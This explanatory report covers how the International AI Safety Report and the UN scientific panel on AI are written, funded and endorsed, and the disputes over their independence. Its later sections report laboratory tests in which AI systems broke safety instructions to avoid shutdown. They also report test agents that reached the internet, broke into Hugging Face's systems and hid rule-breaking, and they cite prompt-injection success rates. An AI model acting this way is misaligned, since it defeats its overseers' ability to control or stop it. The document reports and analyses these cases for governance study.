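# International scientific assessments of AI risk: how government endorsement works and what happens when a major state refuses

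## What is an international scientific assessment of AI risk?

An international scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research, written by experts to inform governments. The experts summarize the findings on a subject, judge how strong the evidence is, and identify where specialists disagree or the answer is unknown. They do not run new experiments or make rules. Governments have long used such assessments for climate change, biodiversity and the dangers of radiation. Since 2023 they have also wanted them for artificial intelligence (AI), where research changes within months and private companies hold much of the data.

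The two main assessments are the International AI Safety Report and one by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as the large models behind chatbots. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The United Nations General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 experts in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and it studies the opportunities of AI as well as the risks.

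In 2026 the United States, where the leading AI developers are based, refused to support either. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, against 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, and the country held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. What does government support add to a document written by independent experts, and what do its readers lose when the United States withholds that support?

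### How an assessment differs from other documents about AI risk

A scientific assessment weighs many existing research results against each other rather than reporting a new one. When the British government commissioned what became the Safety Report, its *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) promised a summary of the best existing research "rather than producing new material". For the 2026 edition, the writers went slightly beyond this by developing forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Policymakers wanted to know what AI might do by 2030, and there was little published research on that to summarise.

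Assessing AI also requires a broader idea of what counts as existing research. Climate assessors can rely on peer-reviewed journals, but an AI assessment limited to journal articles would describe outdated systems. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI researchers often publish important work outside peer review for speed, and that companies keep much of the most current data to themselves.

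A summit declaration is a political text whose wording governments negotiate and then endorse. The countries at the Bletchley Park summit did this with the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, in which they committed to building a shared scientific understanding of AI risks. A declaration has to be acceptable to all its signatories, but nobody has to show that every sentence follows from evidence.

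A company's risk report has a different weakness, since the company is describing its own product. The developer knows far more about the model than any outsider, but it also chooses the tests and decides what to publish. The United Nations Panel observes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Assessors can usefully compare one company's account with those of other companies and with independent work. They cannot compel a company to open its records, however, so where only developers have the information, an assessment depends on what they choose to disclose.

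An assessment also differs from regulation, which imposes legal duties. European Union law, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. An assessment can describe such a duty and evaluate whether it works, but it cannot create one.

### Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive

These assessments deliberately avoid recommending policy. In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that created the UN Panel, member states asked for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". When Britain commissioned the Safety Report, it also ruled out policy and regulatory recommendations.

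An assessment can report scientific findings but cannot recommend policy. For example, the second edition of the Safety Report states that "Reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An assessment could not go on to say that governments should therefore forbid the release of any model that an outside laboratory has not tested.

The first sentence matters to anyone who regulates AI, but it does not recommend a response. One government might demand stricter tests, while another might conclude that testing before release is unreliable and spend its money on monitoring models afterwards. The second sentence recommends one of these responses, which requires a view on how much risk is tolerable and who should pay to reduce it. Research can inform that view but does not settle it. Pouget and colleagues give practical reasons for not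 recommending a response: assessors who prescribe solutions risk their scientific credibility and get drawn into global politics.

In practice, the line between reporting what works and recommending it is thin. Bengio and colleagues conclude that layering several safeguards makes risk management more robust. IISD, a research institute that reports on sustainable development, wrote that their report "recommends" layering and "calls for" strengthening critical infrastructure. The report only lists stronger infrastructure among measures that build resilience, without telling anyone to adopt it. Assessors sometimes blur the line themselves. The UN Panel's members call structured dialogue between developers, states and scientists "critical" and describe a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. A sceptical government could fairly read that as a UN body recommending a larger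 role for the UN.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

The history is short enough to set out in full.

- **November 2023.** At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union, with both the United States and China among them, agreed to support the development of a report on the state of the science. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it.
- **May 2024.** An interim version appeared in time for the next summit, in Seoul: Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, drew on 75 experts.
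- **January 2025.** The first full edition followed, with 96 experts, shortly before a summit in Paris.
- **August 2025.** The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the UN Panel on 26 August, without a vote.
- **February 2026.** The second full edition came out on 3 February. The General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members in the same month, for terms that run, as Minkara (2026) records, from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.
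- **July 2026.** The UN Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before it presented the findings to governments in Geneva. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, partly to complement the newer UN Panel. The new scope excludes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition covered.

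### The evidence dilemma

Both groups of experts say that governments find AI hard to deal with because of an "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) explains that AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers will often have to decide before much evidence exists. Measures taken early may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for the harm, or even unable to prevent it.

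The risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon is an example of this. In 2025, several developers tested new models and had not shown that they would give novices meaningful help, but could not rule it out. It is also uncertain how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment still holds novices back. The developers released the models with extra safeguards. If the danger proves small, these will have restricted some legitimate users for little benefit, but waiting for proof could have meant adding them only after an attack.

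Assessors face the same problem. Work on the January 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well above anything the report described. They included a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had thought out of reach. He added a note at the front asking people to read the risk assessments with these results in mind.

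Several measures can soften the dilemma. Bengio points to agreements that specific evidence will trigger specific safeguards, which let a government or company decide in advance what it will do without acting before it has to. Others would require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. The UN Panel adds better tests and continued measurement after release, and judges the problem "serious but not insurmountable".

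The two reports should not be counted as independent confirmations, because Bengio has led both efforts and the UN Panel's governance chapter cites the Safety Report when it discusses the dilemma. They also differ in emphasis. The Safety Report presents the two errors side by side, while the UN Panel's executive summary mentions only the downside of waiting, although the governance chapter covers both errors.

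A non-prescriptive document has to leave open which error is worse, but a politician can take a position. At the launch of the UN Panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "my message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

### What "endorsement" can mean

People use "endorsement" for almost any act by which a government lends its name to an assessment. These acts, described below from weakest to strongest, commit a government to very different things.

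The lowest level of government involvement is nominating an expert. For the 2026 Safety Report, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each did so, and their nominees made up the Expert Advisory Panel. Not all nominees are officials. For the 2025 edition, Japan nominated someone from the Sony Group, while the United States nominated someone from its Department of Commerce. A government that nominates an expert accepts that the assessment deserves an expert's time, but perhaps not much more.

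The nominees then comment on drafts, which involves governments more closely in the text, but those comments can be objections. Pouget and colleagues quote a brief dissent in which Ireland's representative called the general tone of the 2024 interim report "excessively negative". Ireland nevertheless appears in the lists of both full editions. Bengio and colleagues describe the nominees' contribution as "technical feedback only", and the writers decide what to do with it.

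A government may also be publicly described as a backer of an assessment, and readers can easily mistake a list of countries that nominated experts for a list of countries that agree with the report. The launch press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), called the report "backed by an Expert Advisory Panel" and added that over 30 states and international bodies had nominated the panel's members. This wording attributes the backing to the experts rather than the governments. The report itself includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported its development.

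A government welcomes a report by publicly expressing goodwill towards it, usually in a statement or a resolution. It may be welcoming only the plan for a report. After the Bletchley summit, a British minister told the UK Parliament that all the countries present had "welcomed the UK's initiative". Nobody had started writing the report by then, so the countries' welcome is not evidence of what they thought of its findings.

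Only the last two acts concern the content directly. A government that accepts a report agrees that it is a sound and balanced account of the evidence. Its officials go through the wording only when the government approves a text. The best-known example of approval is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments commission climate assessments. Representatives of its 195 member states approve the summary for policymakers, the short version of each report, line by line. The equivalent body for biodiversity, IPBES, also has governments approve its summaries, typically in less detail.

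Neither AI assessment has a step at which governments accept or approve the text. The Safety Report's independent writers had full discretion over its content, as the UN Panel's members did over theirs. The General Assembly's vote in February 2026 was on who should sit on the UN Panel, and The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that the United States objected strongly. A White House adviser spoke at the Geneva meeting where the UN Panel presented its findings, according to Brookings, but this did not amount to support for them.

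Press accounts often confuse these acts. In a February 2026 newsletter, TIME called the Safety Report "intergovernmental" and described it as "cosigned by 30 governments and international organizations". That sounds like the model used for climate assessments, in which states are responsible for the wording. The published report contains a list of who nominated experts and a disclaimer that the governments involved may not share its views. The number of countries on that list fell from 30 in the 2025 edition to 29 in the 2026 edition because the United States is no longer included. On the published record, then, the United States withheld one of the weaker forms of endorsement, so how much the report lost is less obvious than the headlines implied.

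## How is the International AI Safety Report written, and what do governments do in it?

Most of the 29 countries listed in the report's 2026 edition take part in the writing only through a nominee, who can read a draft and comment on it. Britain also commissions the report, appoints the chair and pays the writers.

### From commission to publication

Britain's role goes back to the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Britain has agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home.

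A British minister chooses the chair. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's procurement notice for the 2026 edition, *International Resource* (2025), describes Bengio as "a direct Ministerial Appointment" whose term the Secretary of State had extended by 12 months. Bengio sets the final scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting and convenes the Expert Advisory Panel. The rules for the first report, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), also gave the chair the final decision on content, including the wording. Those rules formally covered only that report, but the 2026 edition describes much the same arrangement.

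Britain pays for the writing through Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, so the funding does not shrink if another country stops nominating an expert. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave Mila £720,000 to recruit and employ the writers, designers and proofreaders. It awarded the contract without a competition, arguing that the writers had to be accountable to the chair and that hiring them through Bengio's institute ensured this. An earlier contract was worth £200,000 (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). The government's contract register, Contracts Finder (2025), lists another £62,820 for translating the 2026 edition.

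Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. More than 30 people then wrote it, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. The secretariat consisted of nine staff at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and five people at Mila. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits, so British officials handle the text but have no authority over it.

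Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, to companies and civil society groups, and to 24 senior advisers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Bengio and colleagues write that the team considered all this feedback and used it "where appropriate", so formally a comment from the panel's Chinese or German nominee had no more weight than one from Meta or the Royal Society. But the 2024 rules gave nominees, unlike other reviewers, at least two meetings with the chair during drafting and the option of having a dissent printed.

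Bengio excluded companies from reviewing the 2024 interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence for the next edition because they were doing so much of the research. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that reviewed the 2025 edition, is not listed among them.

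The report carries Crown copyright and a number in a British ministry's research series. Ministers write forewords, where they can express opinions that the report's writers avoid. India hosted the summit that followed publication of the 2026 report, and in the foreword the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called fair access to computing power and data "essential".

### What a listed country has agreed to

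The British technology trade association techUK described the report as "backed by more than 30 countries and organisations" in *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 29 nations and three international bodies, so the total exceeds 30 only when the two groups are added together, making 32. A quick reader could take techUK's phrase to mean that more than 30 countries took part.

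The panel's membership has barely changed. The 2024 interim report listed 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and the OECD joined for the 2025 edition. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the United States left and no new members joined. New countries have had no obvious way to join, because Britain formed the panel from the 30 countries it had invited to Bletchley.

A country could count as a member without having nominated anyone. In July 2025, the official list of Bengio's panel showed Australia and the Philippines as "Awaiting nomination". Both later appeared in the 2026 edition. The list still included an American nominee, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce.

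The strongest commitment in the official descriptions is in that July 2025 list, which says panel members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This goes further than giving technical feedback, but it describes the job of the nominees, many of whom do not work in government. They could brief officials on the findings without their governments adopting them.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) describes the report as the work of independent experts and names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as Australia's representative on the panel. Having a representative on the panel does not mean that a country has agreed that the findings are right.

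The nominees still have some influence. Bengio credits them with shaping the scope of the interim report at the outset, and a good technical objection can change a paragraph. The UK government nonetheless says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This cannot be literally true, because the reviewers included officials and companies. It more plausibly means that no government or company could dictate the text.

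### What counts as evidence

The UK government published the rules in February 2024 and said that they drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. But because the field moves quickly, the rules include the caveat that "not all sources used will be peer-reviewed". Writers must still cite only "high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limits of the evidence. The rules do not define high quality, so the writers and their reviewers have to judge it themselves.

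techUK counts 1,451 references in the 2026 edition. An asterisk warns readers about sources with a commercial interest. As Bengio defined it in the interim report, the mark goes on anything an AI company published, and on any preprint (a paper released before peer review) with at least half its authors at an AI company. The later editions use the same mark. In the 2026 edition's table of example language systems, 11 of the 12 sources have one.

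Relying on companies for evidence hardly matters for a list of their products, but it matters more for evidence about their own safeguards. In November 2025, Bengio published a chart of how often attackers succeed with "prompt injection", meaning inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. The success rate had been falling, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The asterisk marks these figures as reported by AI developers.

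The 2024 rules give the report's writers no right to see companies' unpublished data. In the 2025 edition's late news about OpenAI's o3 model, for example, Bengio could report the test scores that OpenAI had chosen to share, but had to add that there was no public information about what the model could do in the real world.

The strength of the report's evidence varies by subject. The 2026 edition describes the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument.

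### How the report shows disagreement

Under the 2024 rules, the chair and secretariat try to bring the panel to consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. The nominees then see a near-final version. Any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but they cannot stop publication.

Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, appears in the interim report's section on differing views. He objected to the report's negative tone and worried that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would make the report less useful to policymakers. A second note asked future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes, and to cover regulation that might reduce the harm. It called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a "significant omission".

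The other 31 nominees did not necessarily agree with every page. Some may have won changes in earlier drafts, and others may have preferred not to object in public.

Neither full edition lists a section for dissenting views in its table of contents, although in July 2025, while the second edition was being prepared, the official page for Bengio's panel still said that such views could be noted. In both editions, the contributors acknowledge that they disagree on some points, but the disagreements described in the text are mostly between researchers. For instance, the 2026 edition reports that some economists expect new work to offset job losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

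This is probably more useful to readers who want to know the state of the science, but it is less useful to those who want to know where governments stand, because they can no longer see which country's nominee objected, or to what.

### The Key Updates

Key Updates are short reports on the subjects that have changed most since the last full edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the field is "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace".

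The first came out in October 2025 and dealt with capabilities. Several models had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the best systems could solve over 60% of a set of real software problems, up from about 40% in late 2024. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than double the number a year earlier.

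The updates seem to have had a narrower review because they were produced quickly. The first update's acknowledgements list five outside readers who commented, and the second's list three. Nearly 50 companies and civil society groups reviewed the full 2026 edition.

The findings age quickly, even with updates. For example, the First Key Update uses the length of software task that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. In a year, this "50% time horizon" rose from 18 minutes to over two hours.

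Four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. The list of key developments gives no percentage for "reliably", but the word implies a success rate well above half. A stricter standard always gives a shorter task, so the half-hour figure does not mean that agents had got worse.

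By December 2026, leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This rough description doesn't specify a success rate, so it cannot be compared directly with either figure. Still, anyone relying on the February edition in December would have badly underestimated what agents could do.

### Criticisms of the process

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticizes the report's 2025 edition as too narrow because it concentrates on technical ways to reduce risk, and argues that reliability is not the same as safety. A hospital's AI system might work exactly as designed, for example, and still contribute to harm because the staff have no time to check its advice. The 2026 edition partly addresses this criticism. The chapter previously called "Technical approaches to risk management" is now "Risk management", and it covers institutional problems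 and society's ability to absorb shocks.

The same edition is open to the complaint again because it covers only emerging risks. Bengio defends this focus on the grounds that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. Leaving the broader concerns to the UN Panel is reasonable for governments that read both reports, but a government that reads only this one will get a partial picture of AI risk.

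The panel also has few members from poorer countries. Its only African members are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and its only Latin American members are Brazil, Chile and Mexico. The International AI Safety Report warns that risks may take different forms in different regions, and estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A wider group reviews the report, which in 2026 included the African Centre for Technology Studies, and Britain published the 2025 executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. But reviewers comment after the chair has settled the report's scope, and translation helps only after the writing is finished. The UN Panel is more representative, as its members come from all five UN regions, according to Brookings.

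The hardest criticism to answer is that so much depends on one government. Bengio has written that it was important that Britain agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists, and the UK government says the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed the procedures, so other countries' nominees had a say in them. There is no public sign that ministers have interfered with a finding, but they have leverage through their power to renew the chair's appointment and the budget. The extension of Bengio's term covered only the 2026 edition, and the contract with Mila was due to end on 31 March 2026, so a third edition needs a new commitment from Britain unless another host takes over.

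## How does the United Nations scientific panel on AI work?

The UN Panel depends on the 193 member states of the General Assembly, none of which can end it alone, whereas the International AI Safety Report depends on one government. The member states appointed the Panel's 40 experts and may decide at a review due in 2027 whether it continues, but they do not check what the experts write in the meantime.

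### What the resolution requires

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the panel. The Secretary-General proposes all 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so the Indian member does not speak for India.

The call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General chose 21 men and 19 women from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members. Eight of the 40 members come from African countries. Members of the UN Panel write its text, whereas the three African members of the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel comment on drafts.

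The panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year. It can also write thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. The panel's mandate covers only civilian AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons, for example.

Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they apply, and members must keep doing so while they serve. Nobody has to publish these disclosures, although donations to the panel must be public.

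Those donations matter because the Assembly provided no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Existing resources are tight. When Guterres presented the panel's first report, he began with the UN's finances. The day before, the Assembly had changed a rule that required the UN to give back "unspent" money that member states had never paid in.

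The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's future at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. It would do so during a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which member states first decided to create the panel. The first members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could in principle close the panel before those terms end.

The safeguards grew stronger over the negotiations. The table compares the adopted text with the UN General Assembly's second and third drafts, both from June 2025.

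| | Second draft | Third draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Limit on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Exchanges with the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Donations | Voluntary | Voluntary and public | Voluntary and public |

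The safeguard against conflicts of interest arguably became weaker during drafting. The second draft covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, and the later texts drop those adjectives. The adopted wording still covers interests that "may affect" a member's impartiality, but it no longer mentions perceived conflicts, which critics have since complained about most.

### The bargain behind it

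Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which lasted eight months and were mostly private. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, counts only two occasions when academics, companies and civil society could take part, for a couple of hours each time.

Governments disagreed most about how involved they should be in the panel. Tony Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Iran said that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

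Both sides had a reasonable case. Governments are more likely to use an assessment that answers their questions, and a country with few AI researchers may have no other way to get its concerns on the agenda. But a government that helps choose the questions can also exclude awkward ones.

*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, proposed more government involvement through a council of 40 member states, which the Assembly did not create. The council would have worked alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, with the aim of combining scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

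The panel's design was broadly a compromise: developing countries got representation, and richer countries got an independent panel that no government can instruct. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country, and the Secretary-General had to consider candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. The resolution also set up a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, partly to help close the gap between rich and poor countries.

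The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records what each side said when the Assembly adopted the text. Iraq, speaking for the developing countries, said that nobody should take their "considerable flexibility" to mean they had given up their core priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

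Governments agreed more easily on limiting the role of technology companies and the UN's own agencies. Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, so member states wanted them to provide only administrative and logistical help.

The negotiators left out much of what they could not settle. Oweke describes the result as a vague resolution that governments adopted out of expediency, with nothing on how the panel should set its rules of procedure. The UN Panel has had to write its own rules, whereas at the IPCC and IPBES a plenary of all member governments decides them.

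### How the panel has organised itself

The panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure. Outsiders know about its methods mainly from a disclaimer in its first report, the UN's answers to common questions, and remarks by the co-chairs.

The members elected Bengio and Ressa at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, and have mostly met online since. The UN does not review or approve their findings. According to the UN disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

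Ressa described a stricter standard when presenting the first report. According to the UN transcript of the briefing, she said that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that what survived "is the minimum we all agree on". This does not quite match the disclaimer, which allows claims that some members reject. The panel has not explained how many objections it takes to remove a claim, or whether a member can publish a dissent. The Safety Report's 2024 rules were clearer on both points.

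Oweke says that many governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, so the resolution refers instead to a working group that spans many UN agencies. But in practice that office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, which also includes people from the UN's telecommunications and education agencies. The UN says the secretariat's role is "enabling" and that it does not direct the scientific work.

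### The report of July 2026

The members wrote their first report in about a month and a half so that it would be ready for the Global Dialogue in July. The UN had announced an annual report for that date, but the panel called its report preliminary. A fuller one is due before the next Dialogue, in May 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is much wider in scope than the 2026 Safety Report, which covers only emerging risks. Its page lists seven domains, including the economy, human rights, child safety and the science of AI itself. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

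The panel supports its point about capabilities with test results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. On safeguards, the panel cites laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and states that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions outside the laboratory.

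Much of the report is about who benefits from AI. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI. The panel also gives examples of AI working well. In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the screening saved many from blindness because an existing care network could treat them.

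Some of the panel's conclusions go further than its evidence supports. The panel cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and near-zero effects in Danish data. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, and a difference in who was studied could explain part of the gap.

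The panel made no recommendations, and reporters at the launch pressed the co-chairs on this. The American government had just restored access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, after withdrawing it, and an Al Jazeera correspondent asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that this was not the panel's role, and that recommendations would politicise its work and damage its ability to present the evidence. Ressa argued that leaving them out made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

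She added that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", at the Global Dialogue. This overstated what the Dialogue can do. It lasts up to two days a year, brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. The UN says the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body. It comes closest to making a decision in 2027, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact.

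### The brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and released an advance unedited version on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

The panel has no power to inspect a company's systems. Its sources included an August report on the incident by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and wider research on how agents come to pursue goals their developers did not intend.

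The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, gives two explanations. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel worries more about the second, which is how developers train agents. Training can leave an agent with its own goals, which it may pursue by deliberately breaking safety rules and hiding that it did so. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

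The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict a severe case and says that nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are, but it does not find that uncertainty reassuring. It suggests that AI safety may now be a matter of security for all countries, and not only of corporate governance, because a local failure could spread across borders. It looks for remedies in the incident reporting and outside scrutiny used in fields such as aviation and medicine.

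These are serious conclusions for a short document. Oweke points out that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, because they are produced within weeks.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel presented a company's failure of oversight as a mystery about machines, shifting blame from the people who built and deployed the agents. Salvaggio (2026) made a similar complaint earlier, in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, about the July report, whose definition of AI does not mention the people who develop it.

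The criticism of the brief's language is fair. The panel says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, but it then describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of their group. That wording implies the agents had a motive, but what a model wrote is weak evidence of one.

The larger argument is less convincing, because a company can be negligent and its agents misaligned at the same time. Tucker and colleagues say the system did exactly what it was built to do, since harmful shortcuts are the logical route for an agent with a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it. Many alignment researchers would call that misalignment. The critics and the panel differ more over the remedy. The critics want to rely on legal liability for companies, while the panel discusses liability but warns that causation may be hard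 to prove and losses may be too large for one firm to pay.

### The dispute over independence

By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The resolution excludes UN employees but not company employees, and the limit on shared affiliations allows up to two members from any one company. Companies build nearly all the leading models, so a panel without their researchers would know less about how those models work. But these members are also helping to assess products that their employers or their employers' competitors sell.

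The most detailed criticism came a week after the July report, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026). They noted that the panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions, and had not published its members' declarations of interests. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", but that the public should not have to take the panel's independence on trust.

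They do not oppose the project, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, the website that published the article, has itself received money from the Omidyar Network and disclosed this under the text.

Critics also object to the panel's use of evidence. They say it relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them for its claims about capabilities, even though it warns that developers design most of the safety tests for their own products. They also say it plays down disagreement among its members, which it is supposed to document, and gives catastrophic risk more prominence than the harms of existing systems, in line with the research interests of some of its best-known members. The last criticism is only partly fair, because most of the seven domains concern effects that people already feel. But the panel has not said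 how it ranked its subjects, so readers cannot tell whether the order reflects the evidence or its members' interests.

In September the British news site Byline Times reported on the panel's donors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, wrote that the panel had close ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. At least one such link has also been reported elsewhere. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet, quotes a disclosure by The Guardian that the Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic.

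A donor to the panel has invested in Anthropic, whose models the panel assesses. The July report includes a box on Anthropic's Mythos, and the September brief examines a failure at OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. There is no public sign that the investment affected either text, but outsiders cannot judge how much the connection matters without knowing the donation's size and terms.

The UN's general answer is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any interest that could create a conflict, and that neither the UN nor the secretariat controls the findings. The panel's disclaimer repeats part of this. That answer deals reasonably well with one of Tucker and colleagues' questions, whether governments filter the text as they do at the IPCC. It does not answer the questions about money, because readers still cannot see the disclosures.

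The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing the declarations and giving a committee the power to make members step aside from particular subjects. They also want donors to pay into a common pool so that no single government's money supports a particular report. The panel could settle much of the argument by publishing its members' declarations, which it can do without asking the Assembly for anything.

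### The vote of November 2026

Governments that support the panel can still disagree about who should steer it. In November 2026, Russia proposed a resolution on AI in the Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic questions before the full Assembly makes the final decision. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

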